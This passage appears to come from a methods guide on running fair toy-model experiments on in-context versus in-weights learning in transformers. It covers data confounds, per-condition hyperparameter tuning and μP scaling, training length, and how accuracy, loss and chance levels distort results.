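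The lowest level of within-class variation had one image per class, the middle levels added random noise to that image, and the highest used all 20 drawings. More variation makes it harder to match the query with images in the prompt, but ICL generally improved, so the added difficulty can't have caused the improvement. However, the levels differ in kind as well as amount, because adding pixel noise is different from changing the handwriting.

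The last experiment made class frequencies uneven. The frequency of the class at rank *r* was proportional to 1/*r*^α, so a larger α means more skew. With 12,800 classes, a million queries would show each class about 78 times at α = 0. At α = 1, they would show the most common class about 100,000 times and the rarest about 8 times. Chan and colleagues tested the ten most common classes separately from the rest. At α = 1, where ICL and IWL coexisted, the network memorised the common classes but not the rare ones. Both results come from the same network, so size, tuning or training length can't explain the difference.

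Comparisons between levels of skew are less clean, because the ICL test in this experiment used the labels of the two most common classes. Those classes make up about 15% of the data at α = 1 and 94% at α = 3. The network has to override what it has memorised about these labels, so some of the loss of ICL at high skew may come from the test itself.

Later work broadly supports the main findings. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) summarises this work as showing that ICL emerges best with many rare tokens, high burstiness and high within-class variation. Without them, ICL takes much more training to emerge or never appears.

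### More classes or more images per class

Singh and colleagues compared two ways of enlarging the dataset to 256,000 image–label pairs. One network trained on 12,800 classes with 20 images each, and the other on 1,600 classes with 160 images each. With more classes, ICL reached a higher peak and faded more slowly. Each condition had two seeds.

Both conditions apparently used the same images. Rotating and flipping Omniglot's 20 drawings of each character produces 160 images, which can be labeled as one class or as eight. If the conditions did share these images, both networks were trained on the same pictures equally often, and only the labels differed. This comparison is much better controlled than one that adds new characters.

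Several explanations for the difference remain. In a million queries, each class would appear 78 times in the first condition and 625 times in the second, and Singh and colleagues suggest that this rarity may explain the difference. The 12,800-class condition also had less variation within each class, and symmetrical characters had several labels. Training that network eight times as long would equalise the exposures per class, but it would also make the result harder to interpret, because ICL fades as training continues.

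The experiment also qualifies the earlier finding on within-class variation. Going from 10 to 20 images per class raised peak ICL, but going from 20 to 160 lowered it. Singh and colleagues conclude that too much variation harms ICL. The kind of variation may matter too, since the first increase added new handwriting and the second apparently added rotated and mirrored copies.

### Task diversity and repetition

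In-context regression lets researchers compare a trained network with exact formulas for memorising and generalising. A task is a vector *w* of eight numbers. The prompt gives up to 16 examples, each an input *x* and a value *y* = *w*·*x* + noise, and the network predicts the value for each new input. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) chose *M* tasks before training and based every training prompt on one of them.

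A network that had memorised all *M* tasks could do best on them by averaging their vectors, giving more weight to those that fit the examples in the prompt:

weight of task *i* ∝ exp(−Σ(*y* − *w*ᵢ·*x*)² / 2σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. A network that had learned to solve regression problems in general would instead use ridge regression,

*ŵ* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + σ²*I*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*y*,

where *X* and *y* contain the prompt's inputs and values and *I* is the identity matrix. The training tasks don't appear in this formula, so it works equally well on new ones.

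In the main experiment, every network trained on 500,000 batches of 256 prompts, or 128 million in total. Networks trained on few tasks behaved like the memorising formula, while those trained on many came close to ridge regression and could solve new tasks. But because the total number of prompts was fixed, the number per task fell from 2 million with 64 tasks to about 3,900 with 32,768. The networks trained on many tasks may have generalised only because they hadn't seen each task often enough to memorise it.

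To test this, Raventós and colleagues kept the number of tasks fixed and increased the batch size to 512 and then 1,024. The extra prompts moved the networks towards memorising up to a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and closer to ridge regression above it. If rarity were the whole explanation, they should have moved every network towards memorising.

The number of prompts per task doesn't determine the outcome on its own. A network with 8,192 tasks at the original batch size and one with 32,768 tasks at four times the batch size both get 15,625 prompts per task, but they are on opposite sides of the threshold.

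A larger batch also makes each weight update less noisy, so the researchers repeated the test by doubling the number of steps instead. The threshold did not change, and it also held in smaller networks that trained four times as long. But it depends on the network as well as the data. Weight decay lowered it, and extra width or depth raised it in the smaller networks.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same shift from memorising to generalising across several kinds of task. It compares the networks after 100,000 training steps, so increasing the number of tasks again reduced how often each one was repeated.

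Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, argue that the shift depends on how fast the network memorises rather than on whether it runs out of room to memorise. In their simplified network, one part memorises labels while another learns to read the prompt. Early in training, the second part learns at a rate proportional to *c*/*N*, where *N* is the number of examples in the prompt and *c* measures the error that memorisation has not yet removed. If memorisation finishes first, *c* falls to zero and ICL never develops. Adding more items to memorise slows the first part and gives the second time to learn.

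*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) tested this account by directly changing the speeds of generalisation and memorisation. The networks predicted sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. The networks began to generalise at about 94 chains. Slowing the generalising circuit, with the architecture and data unchanged, roughly doubled that threshold. Speeding up memorisation, by giving the network the identity of each sequence's chain, raised it about tenfold.

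Gibson and colleagues estimate that above about 7,000 chains the network lacks the capacity to memorise them, however long it trains. Between the two thresholds, it generalises first and memorises later. Training longer to match exposures could therefore reverse a result at 1,000 chains but should not at 10,000.

The number of tasks is also different from their range, since more tasks can be drawn from the same range. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes networks trained on regression tasks from a limited region of a sphere. The networks handled tasks from the opposite side only when the region's angle reached about 120°.

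A researcher can limit changes in composition by adding tasks to the existing set instead of drawing a new one. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses such nested sets, so every condition includes one task on which all the networks can be compared. A network trained on a larger set still sees fewer examples of that task, unless it is also trained for longer.

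### Selecting natural text

In real text, a researcher can't usually change one property without changing others. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) studied how repeated pairs of tokens affect the formation of induction heads. Inserting or deleting pairs would have broken the grammar, so they selected passages instead. They cut web text into chunks as long as the network's context, the stretch of text it reads at once, and chose chunks so that a set percentage contained no repeated pair. Chunks of 64 tokens gave them enough examples with and without repeated pairs, whereas almost every 1,024-token chunk contains a repeated pair.

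This let them vary repetition while holding batch size and context length fixed. Selection can still change other properties, since passages without repeated pairs probably differ in subject and style. Separate experiments on batch size and context length helped to show which effects came from repetition:

| Change | Tokens per update | Repeats per chunk | When induction heads form, in updates | How quickly they then strengthen |
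|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger batch | More | Same | Earlier | No clear change |
| Longer context | More | More | Earlier | Faster |
| More chunks with repeats | Same | More | No clear change | Faster |

The two rows besides context length suggest that the number of tokens per update affects when the heads form, and that repetition affects how quickly they strengthen. Changing only context length would not have explained either effect. A longer context also gives a head more tokens to search through, which may delay its formation once the other two effects level off.

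Aoyama and colleagues then generated text from the pair statistics of real text, which let them control repetition more precisely. They set how often a token had already appeared in the sequence (frequency) and how often a repeated token was followed by the same token as before (reliability). Multiplying the two gives the rate of repeated pairs. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not with those values swapped, although the rate is 0.09 in both cases. Controlling only the rate of repeated pairs would not have revealed this difference.

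The unit of training time matters too. For batch size *B* and context length *C*, they found that

updates before induction heads form ≈ *T* / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62),

where *T* is a constant. Doubling the batch size therefore reduces the number of updates by about 23% but increases the number of tokens by about 55%. Larger batches make induction heads form earlier by one measure and later by the other. All the networks that the researchers trained themselves used the same peak learning rate, although the best rate often changes with batch size, so tuning could account for part of the batch-size effect.

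## Tuning each condition fairly

Using the same learning rate for every network favours the networks it suits, even though it holds one more setting fixed. A rate that works well for one network may be far too high for another. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best rate for a simple image classifier fell by roughly a factor of ten as its width grew from 256 to 8,192, and the narrowest network's best rate gave very poor results on the widest.

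### How a shared rate can reverse a ranking

Suppose a researcher trains two networks at five learning rates and gets these invented losses, where lower is better:

| Learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 64 | 1.20 | 1.08 | 0.97 | **0.90** | 0.98 |
| Width 256 | 0.86 | **0.80** | 0.88 | 1.05 | 1.60 |

At a learning rate of 0.001, the wide network's loss is 0.28 lower than the narrow network's, and at 0.004 it is 0.15 higher. When each network has its own best rate, the wide one's loss is 0.10 lower. A researcher who tuned the narrow network and reused its rate would conclude that width increases the loss. One who tuned the wide network and reused its rate would correctly conclude that width helps, but would overestimate the benefit nearly threefold. The two losses are equal at some rate between 0.002 and 0.004, and using that rate for both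 networks would hide the effect. Running more seeds wouldn't correct any of these errors.

In the running example, a learning rate that suited model B could likewise have made the narrower model A train too slowly to acquire in-context learning in the time allowed.

*Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) describes a likely real case of unfair tuning. In associative recall, the network reads pairs of keys and values, then returns the value for a given key. Transformers learned this over a wide range of learning rates. Recurrent models, which carry a running summary of the text instead of looking back at each token, learned it only in a narrow range that an earlier study's grid of rates could miss. Some of the reported gap between the architectures may therefore have come from tuning. Tuning didn't make them equivalent, though. A well-tuned one-layer Mamba, which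 is a recurrent model, solved the task, while a one-layer attention model failed.

### The effect at fixed settings and the effect after tuning

Write *L*(*x*, η) for the loss of network *x* at learning rate η. The invented table can answer two different questions about width:

- Effect at fixed settings: *L*(wide, η) − *L*(narrow, η)
- Effect after tuning: min *L*(wide, η) − min *L*(narrow, η), with each minimum taken over η

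Both comparisons are legitimate. Training both networks at the same learning rate suits a researcher who wants to know how width affects training when nothing else changes, or who will apply a change without retuning. The result holds only for the chosen rate, and here it is −0.28 at one rate and +0.15 at another. Tuning the rate separately for each network suits a researcher who is choosing between designs and would tune either one before using it. The result is −0.10, but the networks now differ in learning rate as well as width, so if the wide one formed an induction head earlier, its learning rate could be the reason.

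Widening the network at the narrow one's best rate raises the loss by 0.15, and retuning then lowers it by 0.25, for a net decrease of 0.10. Reporting both changes shows how much of the final result depends on retuning.

### A sweep for every condition

The most direct remedy is to sweep the learning rate separately for each network. Training A and B at seven learning rates, with three seeds per rate, takes 42 runs. Trying three values of weight decay as well raises the total to 126, which is practical for most toy models.

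Each condition needs an equal chance to improve through tuning. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimisers on language models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The usual baseline is AdamW, which adjusts each weight's step to the typical size of its recent gradients. Several papers had reported optimisers that reached the same loss twice as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no other optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the advantage fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

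Giving every optimiser the same settings would not have been fair either. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. Doubling Soap's learning rate from its best value shrank its lead over a competitor. The ranking also depended on the amount of training. Muon, which treats each weight matrix as a whole instead of adjusting weights one by one, did best with up to four times the standard amount of data, but Soap and a similar optimiser, Kron, overtook it with eight times as much.

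To keep the search manageable, Wen and colleagues tuned one setting at a time, holding the others at their current best values. They kept a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until no change did. With eight settings and five values each, one pass takes about 40 runs, while a full grid would take 390,625. This method can miss improvements that require changing two settings together.

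An equal number of trials doesn't guarantee equal tuning. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, tried 23 combinations of settings for AdamW and 23 for Muon on each of four tasks. They then calculated how much worse the result would have been, on average, with fewer random picks from the same 23:

| Combinations tried | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% worse | 13.7% worse |
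| 5 | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

A study that tried one combination for each would therefore put Muon at a disadvantage. As Akhtar and colleagues note, these figures depend on the ranges searched, since 23 combinations may cover one optimiser's useful settings better than another's. In all four tasks, a variant of Muon in the same study did best at the lowest learning rate and highest weight decay tested. When the best value found is at the edge of the range, a better one may lie outside it, so the researcher should extend the sweep.

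A larger search is also more likely to find a good score by chance. Akhtar and colleagues chose settings in short runs with one seed, then measured performance in full-length runs with five seeds. For a toy model, a researcher can choose settings on one group of seeds and report results from another.

Reporting the whole learning-rate curve from a sweep requires no further training. The curve shows whether one network performs better at every rate or only at its best one, whether the best rate is at the edge of the sweep, and how much a poor choice would hurt performance. In *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025), Muon's best rate changed with width on a language-modelling task, but the loss curve was so flat that reusing a narrow model's rate barely increased the loss. The curve still depends on every setting the sweep held fixed, and it doesn't reduce the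 comparison to a single number.

### Scaling rules

Sweeping every large model takes too much compute, so researchers often tune a narrow one and convert its settings. The best-known conversion is maximal update parametrisation (μP). *Tensor Programs V* extends it to Adam, on which AdamW is based. In the example below, the narrow network has a width of 64 and a best learning rate of 0.004, and the new network is *m* = 4 times as wide.

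| | Rule | Width 64 | Width 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings: initial variance | Unchanged | 1 | 1 |
| Embeddings: learning rate | Unchanged | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Hidden matrices: initial variance | Divide by *m* | 1/64 | 1/256 |
| Hidden matrices: learning rate | Divide by *m* | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Output matrix: initial variance | Divide by *m*² | 1/64 | 1/1,024 |
| Output matrix: learning rate | Divide by *m* | 0.004 | 0.001 |

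Attention needs one more change. A standard head divides the product of query and key by the square root of the head dimension, while μP divides it by the head dimension itself, apart from a constant. If both networks have 4 heads, the head dimension grows from 16 to 64, and the multiplier falls from 1/4 to 1/16 under μP instead of to the standard 1/8. If the wide network has 16 heads of dimension 16, the multiplier stays at 1/4.

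The rules keep updates comparable because of how a hidden unit adds up its inputs. At width *n*, it sums *n* inputs, each multiplied by a weight. The initial weights are random, so their contributions mostly cancel and the sum grows only with √*n*, which an initial variance of 1/*n* offsets. During training, Adam moves every weight by about the learning rate η, in a direction that depends on that weight's input. On similar inputs these changes add up, so the sum changes by about *n* × η.

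For inputs of size 1, the change is 64 × 0.004 = 0.256 in the narrow network. The same rate would give 256 × 0.004 = 1.024 in the wide one, and a rate of 0.001 would give 0.256 again. An embedding lookup doesn't sum over the width, so its rate can stay the same. At the output matrix, the changes that training makes to the hidden units tend to align with the output weights, so their effects on the output also add up. Giving the output weights a smaller initial variance keeps that total from growing with width.

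A fixed learning rate also means different things under different scaling rules. If the rate is set to 0.004 at both widths, standard scaling uses it for every weight, but μP treats it as a base rate, and most weights in the wide network train at 0.001. A paper that reports a fixed learning rate therefore needs to state which scaling it used.

The rule saves a lot of compute for large models. *Tensor Programs V* tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion, and the tuning took 7% of the compute needed to train the large model. For toy models the saving is small and the rule is less dependable. In the paper's tests, settings generally transferred once networks had a width of about 256 and trained for about 5,000 steps. Small heads made the results noisy, and the paper recommends keeping queries and keys at about 32 dimensions. A network of width 64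 with 16-dimensional heads is below both sizes. A sensible compromise is to use the rule to predict the wide network's rate, then test a few rates around it. With three rates and three seeds, that takes 9 runs instead of the 21 in a full sweep.

### Why weight decay belongs in the same sweep

In the common version of AdamW, each step changes a weight *w* to

(1 − ηλ)*w* − η*u*,

where λ is the weight decay and *u* is an update of size about 1. The learning rate therefore controls both the update and the decay. If successive updates point in unrelated directions, each one adds about η² to the average squared weight, while decay removes about 2ηλ times that average. The two balance when

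typical weight = √(η / 2λ), and relative change per step = √(2ηλ).

Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, explain why this matters for tuning. Early in training, the learning rate sets the relative size of each update. Later, only the product ηλ matters. For hidden matrices of width 64, whose weights start at a typical size of 1/8, the formulas give:

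| η | λ | ηλ | First step, relative to weights | Late step, relative to weights | Late weight size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.1 | 0.0004 | 3.2% | 2.8% | 0.14 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.8% | 1.4% | 0.07 |
| 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.0004 | 0.8% | 2.8% | 0.035 |

A sweep that changes only the learning rate, as from the first row to the second, alters both early and late training. Changing the learning rate while holding the product ηλ fixed, as from the first row to the third, alters the early steps but not the late ones. It also makes the final weights a quarter as large. That may not matter in a network that rescales its activations, but weight size is a suspected cause of grokking. Training also takes time to reach this balance. With ηλ = 0.0004, decay needs 2,500 steps to shrink the initial weights to 37% of their size, so a toy model trained for 1,000 steps may never reach it.

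Some versions of AdamW shrink weights by λ alone at each step, so a reported weight decay is hard to interpret without the update formula. Published studies also differ in what they hold fixed. For example, *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) keeps ηλ constant when switching optimisers but does not tune each architecture separately.

### Do the scaling rules work?

Kosson and colleagues found that μP transferred learning rates well between language models of different widths only when they multiplied λ by *m* as they divided η by *m*, keeping ηλ fixed. μP assumes that a layer's updates line up with its inputs much more closely than its weights do. In their measurements, this was true only briefly. After that, relative updates needed to be the same size at every width, which keeping ηλ fixed achieves. They conclude that the lower learning rate in wide networks mainly acts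 as a longer warm-up, a period of smaller steps at the start. Adding an explicit warm-up that rises exponentially gave much of the same benefit.

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, gave a different explanation. They identified four differences between μP and a standard scheme that divides every learning rate by the width, and tested all 16 combinations with one seed per configuration. Most of μP's benefit came from not reducing the embedding learning rate. With that one change, the standard scheme roughly matched μP, and reversing it in μP made training unstable again.

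These explanations are compatible, because each study held fixed what the other varied. Kalra and Barkeshli kept ηλ independent of width in both schemes, so their comparison couldn't show its importance. Kosson and colleagues left the embedding rate unscaled throughout.

Hyperparameters that transfer across widths may not transfer across depths or training lengths. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), μP worked across widths on image classification but not when the target network was much deeper than the tuned one. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that the best peak learning rate transfers across widths but falls as training gets longer.

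Scaling rules can also change the result of a comparison. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, revisited the finding that Muon's advantage shrinks in larger models. With μP and suitably scaled weight decay, Muon stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The advantage quickly disappeared when they used the same learning rate and weight decay at every size. When they gave Muon a scaling rule that works for AdamW, it was less than 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW at the largest size.

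Poorly scaled settings could therefore explain some of the decline that Wen and colleagues saw. They predicted settings for their largest models from smaller ones, and confirmed the prediction with a full sweep only for AdamW. Small errors matter because loss improves slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues estimate that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in the compute needed. But the two studies also used different batch sizes and amounts of data, so tuning may not explain the whole disagreement.

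### When tuning removes the effect

Some researchers study behaviour that good tuning would eliminate, such as the long delay in grokking. They could reasonably object that tuning every condition leaves them with nothing to study.

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, provide a clear example. They trained image classifiers whose initial weights ranged from very small to very large, and measured the gap in test accuracy between the best and worst initial scales. They compared several optimisers, including stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. With batches of 128 images, the gaps were:

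| Training recipe | Gap in test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 26.5 points |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 23.8 points |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 points |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, with a penalty on large weights | 0.3 points |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 points |
| Well-tuned SGD | 0.0 points |

At the lowest SGD learning rate, every network fitted at least 99.5% of its training examples, so the gap didn't come from a failure to learn them. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data barely changed the gap. Das and colleagues propose that, under plain SGD, how much the effect of a network's initial scale fades depends on the sum of η² over all steps, divided by the batch size, where η is the learning rate. By that measure, the longer run increased the fading factor about 17 times, while raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1 increased it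 10,000 times.

Das and colleagues would have missed a large effect if they had reported only the well-tuned recipe, while reporting only the first row might have led readers to expect initial scale to matter in ordinary training. The objection is therefore a good reason to study the effect at fixed settings, provided that the researcher states them and shows how far the effect extends, but it doesn't justify tuning only one condition.

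A researcher can also tune on a measure other than the behaviour under study. To study a delay in generalisation, for example, they could choose the learning rate at which each network best fits the training data, then measure the delay at that rate and several nearby rates. Tuning for the shortest delay would remove the effect, and tuning for the longest would exaggerate it.

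## Choosing how long to train and what to measure

Even well-tuned networks learn at different speeds, so measuring them at the same step can catch them at different stages. Suppose the in-context learning (ICL) accuracy of two networks follows the same curve, rising and then falling, but one network takes four times as many steps to reach each point. The numbers here are invented:

| Training steps | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 16 million |
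|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast network | 60% | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Slow network | 52% | 60% | 90% | 80% |

The fast network is 30 points better than the other if training stops at 1 million steps and 20 points worse if it stops at 16 million, although both networks peak at 90%. Stopping time is a hidden factor here because it determines which network looks better, even though it is the same for both.

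### In-context learning that fades

The 2022 experiments by Stephanie Chan and colleagues stopped at 500,000 steps. In 2023, Singh and colleagues trained the same kind of 12-layer network for up to 50 million steps. Each character kept its label and every training prompt was bursty, so the network could solve the task completely either by copying labels from the prompt or by memorising them. Singh's team reused the 2022 tests, measuring in-context learning (ICL) on newly labelled characters, where guessing is right 50% of the time, and in-weights learning (IWL) on familiar characters missing from the prompt, where guessing is right 1 time in 1,600.

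ICL had not yet peaked at 500,000 steps. It later peaked and then faded, while IWL slowly improved and the training loss kept falling, so anyone watching only the loss would have missed the fade. The network had not run out of new prompts, since 50 million batches of 32 make 1.6 billion sequences, and roughly 10²⁷ are possible.

Singh and colleagues ran two seeds per setting and saw no qualitative difference between the seeds. Changing the depth did not prevent the decline in ICL. ICL faded sooner when they replaced the images with token embeddings from LLaMA language models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) repeated the image experiment with four seeds and 40 million steps, and ICL again rose early and then gradually declined.

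The number of steps is also an imperfect measure of how much training has happened. The learning rate in these experiments falls as the inverse square root of the step number, so a run of 50 million steps has 100 times as many steps as a run of 500,000, but its summed learning rate is only about ten times as large. Many other schedules lower the rate to a set value by the planned end of training, so a checkpoint halfway through a long run is not equivalent to a finished run of half the length.

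### How the width experiment removed a confound

Singh and colleagues suspected that ICL faded because it competed with memorisation for room in the residual stream, the running total that carries information between layers. If so, a wider network should reduce the competition. They found that wider networks reached a higher ICL peak and lost the ability more slowly.

The researchers pointed out that width might simply make a network better at ICL, which would also explain that result. To separate the two explanations, they trained networks of different widths on data that only one strategy could solve.

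| Training data | Labels | Query's character in the prompt | Effect of more width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strategies work | Fixed | Yes | ICL peaks higher and fades more slowly |
| ICL only | New in every prompt | Yes | No consistent benefit |
| IWL only | Fixed | No | Consistent benefit |

If width directly improved ICL, it should have helped on the ICL-only data, but it didn't consistently help there. Width did help memorisation, which by itself should have made memorisation replace ICL sooner. ICL lasted longer instead, so reduced competition is the more likely explanation.

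The argument has some gaps, because the experiment had only two seeds per setting and the same learning-rate schedule may not have suited every width equally. Final accuracy can also hide a benefit if every network gets close to 100%. When Kapl and colleagues trained four designs on ICL-only data, all of them nearly reached 100% by 1 million steps, and only the timing differed. ICL-only data also removes any help that ICL gets from memorisation, which later turned out to matter.

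Singh and colleagues found a second line of evidence by regularising the model, adding a penalty on the squared weights to the loss. As they strengthened the penalty, ICL no longer faded during the training they tested, and IWL began to decline instead. They concluded that ICL needs smaller weights than memorisation does. At penalty strengths above 0.0001, however, ICL did fade, and IWL never developed.

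They then applied weight decay to one part of the network at a time. ICL still faded with decay on the attention layers alone, but it lasted much better with decay on either the MLPs or the image encoder. This fits the idea that the network stores memorised labels in its MLPs, though decay on the encoder could also have made individual characters harder to recognise.

### How the finding has held up

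ICL doesn't always fade. In *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning* (2024), Chan, Chen and colleagues, a different group from the 2022 one, trained small transformers on prompts that always contained the answer. ICL had not declined after millions of steps on synthetic vectors. On handwritten characters, it weakened after a few million steps but did not disappear.

The synthetic prompts contained one labelled example, so the network could copy the only label it saw. The character prompts contained two, so it had to work out which one matched. Bryan Chan and colleagues suggest that ICL fades when it is less accurate than memorisation. ICL can fail in more ways when it has to find a match. But the two experiments also used different kinds of input and very different numbers of classes, so this comparison can't confirm the explanation.

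A cleaner test changed only the noise in the synthetic inputs. ICL faded as the training set grew when the noise level was 0.2, but persisted when it was 0.4. The higher noise makes memorisation less reliable. However, fading with more data isn't quite the same as fading with more training. Every network had 50,000 updates, so those with larger training sets also saw each example fewer times.

#### Cooperation as well as competition

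Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the rise and fall in a network small enough to take apart. It had two attention layers, no MLPs and 12,800 classes, and each prompt contained two labelled images. They found that the strategy replacing ICL was a hybrid, which they call context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). The network recalls which label belongs to the query, but only if that label appears somewhere in the prompt. They used four tests to tell the strategies apart:

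| Test | Query's character in the prompt | Its usual label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| ICL | Yes, with a new label | No |
| IWL | No | No |
| CIWL | No | Yes, next to a different character |
| Flip | Yes, with the other character's label | Yes, next to the other character |

On the flip test, a network that relies on the prompt scores 100% and one that relies on its memory scores 0%. The network's accuracy on this test was high at first and later fell to zero. By then, it scored 98.7% on the CIWL test when choosing between the prompt's two labels, but only 0.08% on the ordinary IWL test. A researcher who ran only the ICL and IWL tests would have seen one ability disappear and almost nothing replace it.

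The two strategies share the second layer, which copies a label from the prompt. The main change is in the first layer, where heads switch from attending to the previous token to attending to their own. Sharing the second layer helps ICL form. On ICL-only data, the network made little progress from scratch, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer of a network that had finished ordinary training.

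That second layer came from a network that had gone through an ICL phase, which could have explained the result, so the researchers took second layers from a network trained only on CIWL data. Layers taken between about 10 and 32 million training sequences still allowed ICL to develop, while earlier and later ones did not. The two strategies therefore cooperate during part of training, though they later compete.

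To explain why ICL loses in the end, Singh and colleagues (2025) wrote a simplified loss:

loss = (ICL error + μ) × CIWL error + α × overlap.

The overlap term is large when the network keeps both versions of the first layer. If μ is above zero, ICL develops first because it is faster, but CIWL eventually replaces it because perfect CIWL can bring the product to zero and perfect ICL can't. If μ is zero, the faster strategy develops and is not replaced.

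ICL may be slightly less accurate than CIWL because it has to match two different drawings of a character. The researchers therefore changed the data so that exactly the same image appeared in the prompt and the query, and ICL persisted. ICL also did not decline in the 12-layer network, but this evidence is weaker because the comparison run there had not completely lost ICL.

The small network also limits what the weight-decay results can explain. ICL faded even though the network has no MLPs, so fading can't always require storing labels in MLPs.

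#### Explanations that don't depend on induction heads

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* treats the rise and fall as a trade-off between simplicity and fit. A strategy that generalises is simpler, so the network favours it early. Memorising fits the training data better, and its advantage builds up as training continues. After *N* steps, the log of the odds in favour of memorising is

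γ*N*^(1−α) × Δ*L* − *C*,

where Δ*L* is how much lower the loss is with memorising, *C* is the penalty for its extra complexity, and γ and α are constants fitted to the trained networks. The two strategies are equally favoured when this equals zero, which gives

*N** = (*C* / γΔ*L*)^(1/(1−α)).

If α were 0.5, doubling *C* would quadruple the time before memorising takes over. More tasks raise *C* and shrink Δ*L*, so this time grows faster than the number of tasks. With enough tasks, memorising might not take over within any practical run.

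The account predicted the networks' behaviour closely in three kinds of task. In one, the network estimates the mix of coloured balls in an urn from a sequence of draws. A one-layer transformer learned this task without forming induction heads, and it still switched from its general strategy to memorising. Induction heads therefore can't be necessary for this switch, even if they implement it in the image task.

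The same work found that wider MLPs led to more memorising, whereas Singh and colleagues (2023) found that a wider residual stream preserved ICL. These results are compatible because they concern the widths of different parts of the network.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, removed circuits altogether by studying kernel regression, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between prompts and so can't develop new internal features. On in-context regression, the model first learned the average training task, then something close to the general solution, and finally the memorising solution. They checked their theory against models fitted to up to 50,000 prompts and calculated the behaviour for larger numbers of prompts.

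In their account, the general solution is an early approximation to the memorising one. Memorising also requires finer statistical details of the training tasks, which take longer to learn. They tested this on transformers by removing those details while keeping the number of tasks the same, and memorisation came much later. Competition between circuits is therefore not needed to explain the regression task, but this doesn't overturn the direct evidence of competition in the image networks.

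### Accuracy, loss and chance levels

Accuracy measures only whether the network's answer is right, while loss depends on the probability the network gives the correct label. With two possible labels and probability *p* on the correct one, the loss is −ln *p*. If *p* rises from 0.45 to 0.55 on every question, accuracy jumps from 0% to 100%, but the loss only falls from 0.80 to 0.60. If *p* then rises to 0.95, accuracy stays at 100% and the loss falls to 0.05. A sudden jump in accuracy can therefore come from a gradual change in the network, and accuracy can stay flat while the network changes a lot.

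In the experiments on fading ICL by Singh and colleagues (2023), the networks had 100% accuracy on training prompts while their loss was still falling. The researchers suggest that the remaining loss may favour memorisation, because attention never puts all its weight on the matching examples.

Loss can also mislead, particularly when turned into a score. A common ICL score for language models subtracts the loss at about the 500th token from the loss at about the 50th, to show how much the extra context helps. In models of up to 3 billion parameters, Kapl and colleagues saw this score fall during training while the models got better at learning tasks from ten examples. The score fell because predictions of early tokens improved more than predictions of later ones.

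The cut-off for counting an ability as present affects when it seems to appear or disappear. In the invented table, the fast network still has ICL at 16 million steps with a cut-off of 55%, but has lost it with a cut-off of 75%. A stricter test can have a similar effect. In shorter runs with 12,800 classes, Singh and colleagues (2023) saw a clear decline on a flipped-label test while the standard ICL test still showed none.

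Scores also need a common baseline. Kapl and colleagues rescale multiple-choice accuracy *a* using the chance level *c*:

rescaled accuracy = 100 × (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

On the rescaled measure, guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100. In the running example, ICL accuracies of 52% and 90% become 4 and 80. The IWL test is harder to compare because chance is 1% for model A's 100 classes and 0.0625% for model B's 1,600. If both models scored 5%, their rescaled scores would be similar, at 4.0 and 4.9, but A's accuracy would be 5 times chance and B's would be 80 times chance. Neither calculation accounts for how much harder it is to choose among 1,600 labels than among 100.

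A more direct solution is to give both networks the same number of options. Singh and colleagues (2025) did this by comparing only the probabilities of the two labels in the prompt, which makes chance 50% on the ICL, CIWL and flip tests. However, a network can then score well while giving both labels very little probability. If it gives 2% to the correct label, 1% to the other and 97% to a memorised label, its answer still counts as correct. Reporting unrestricted accuracy as well would reveal this.

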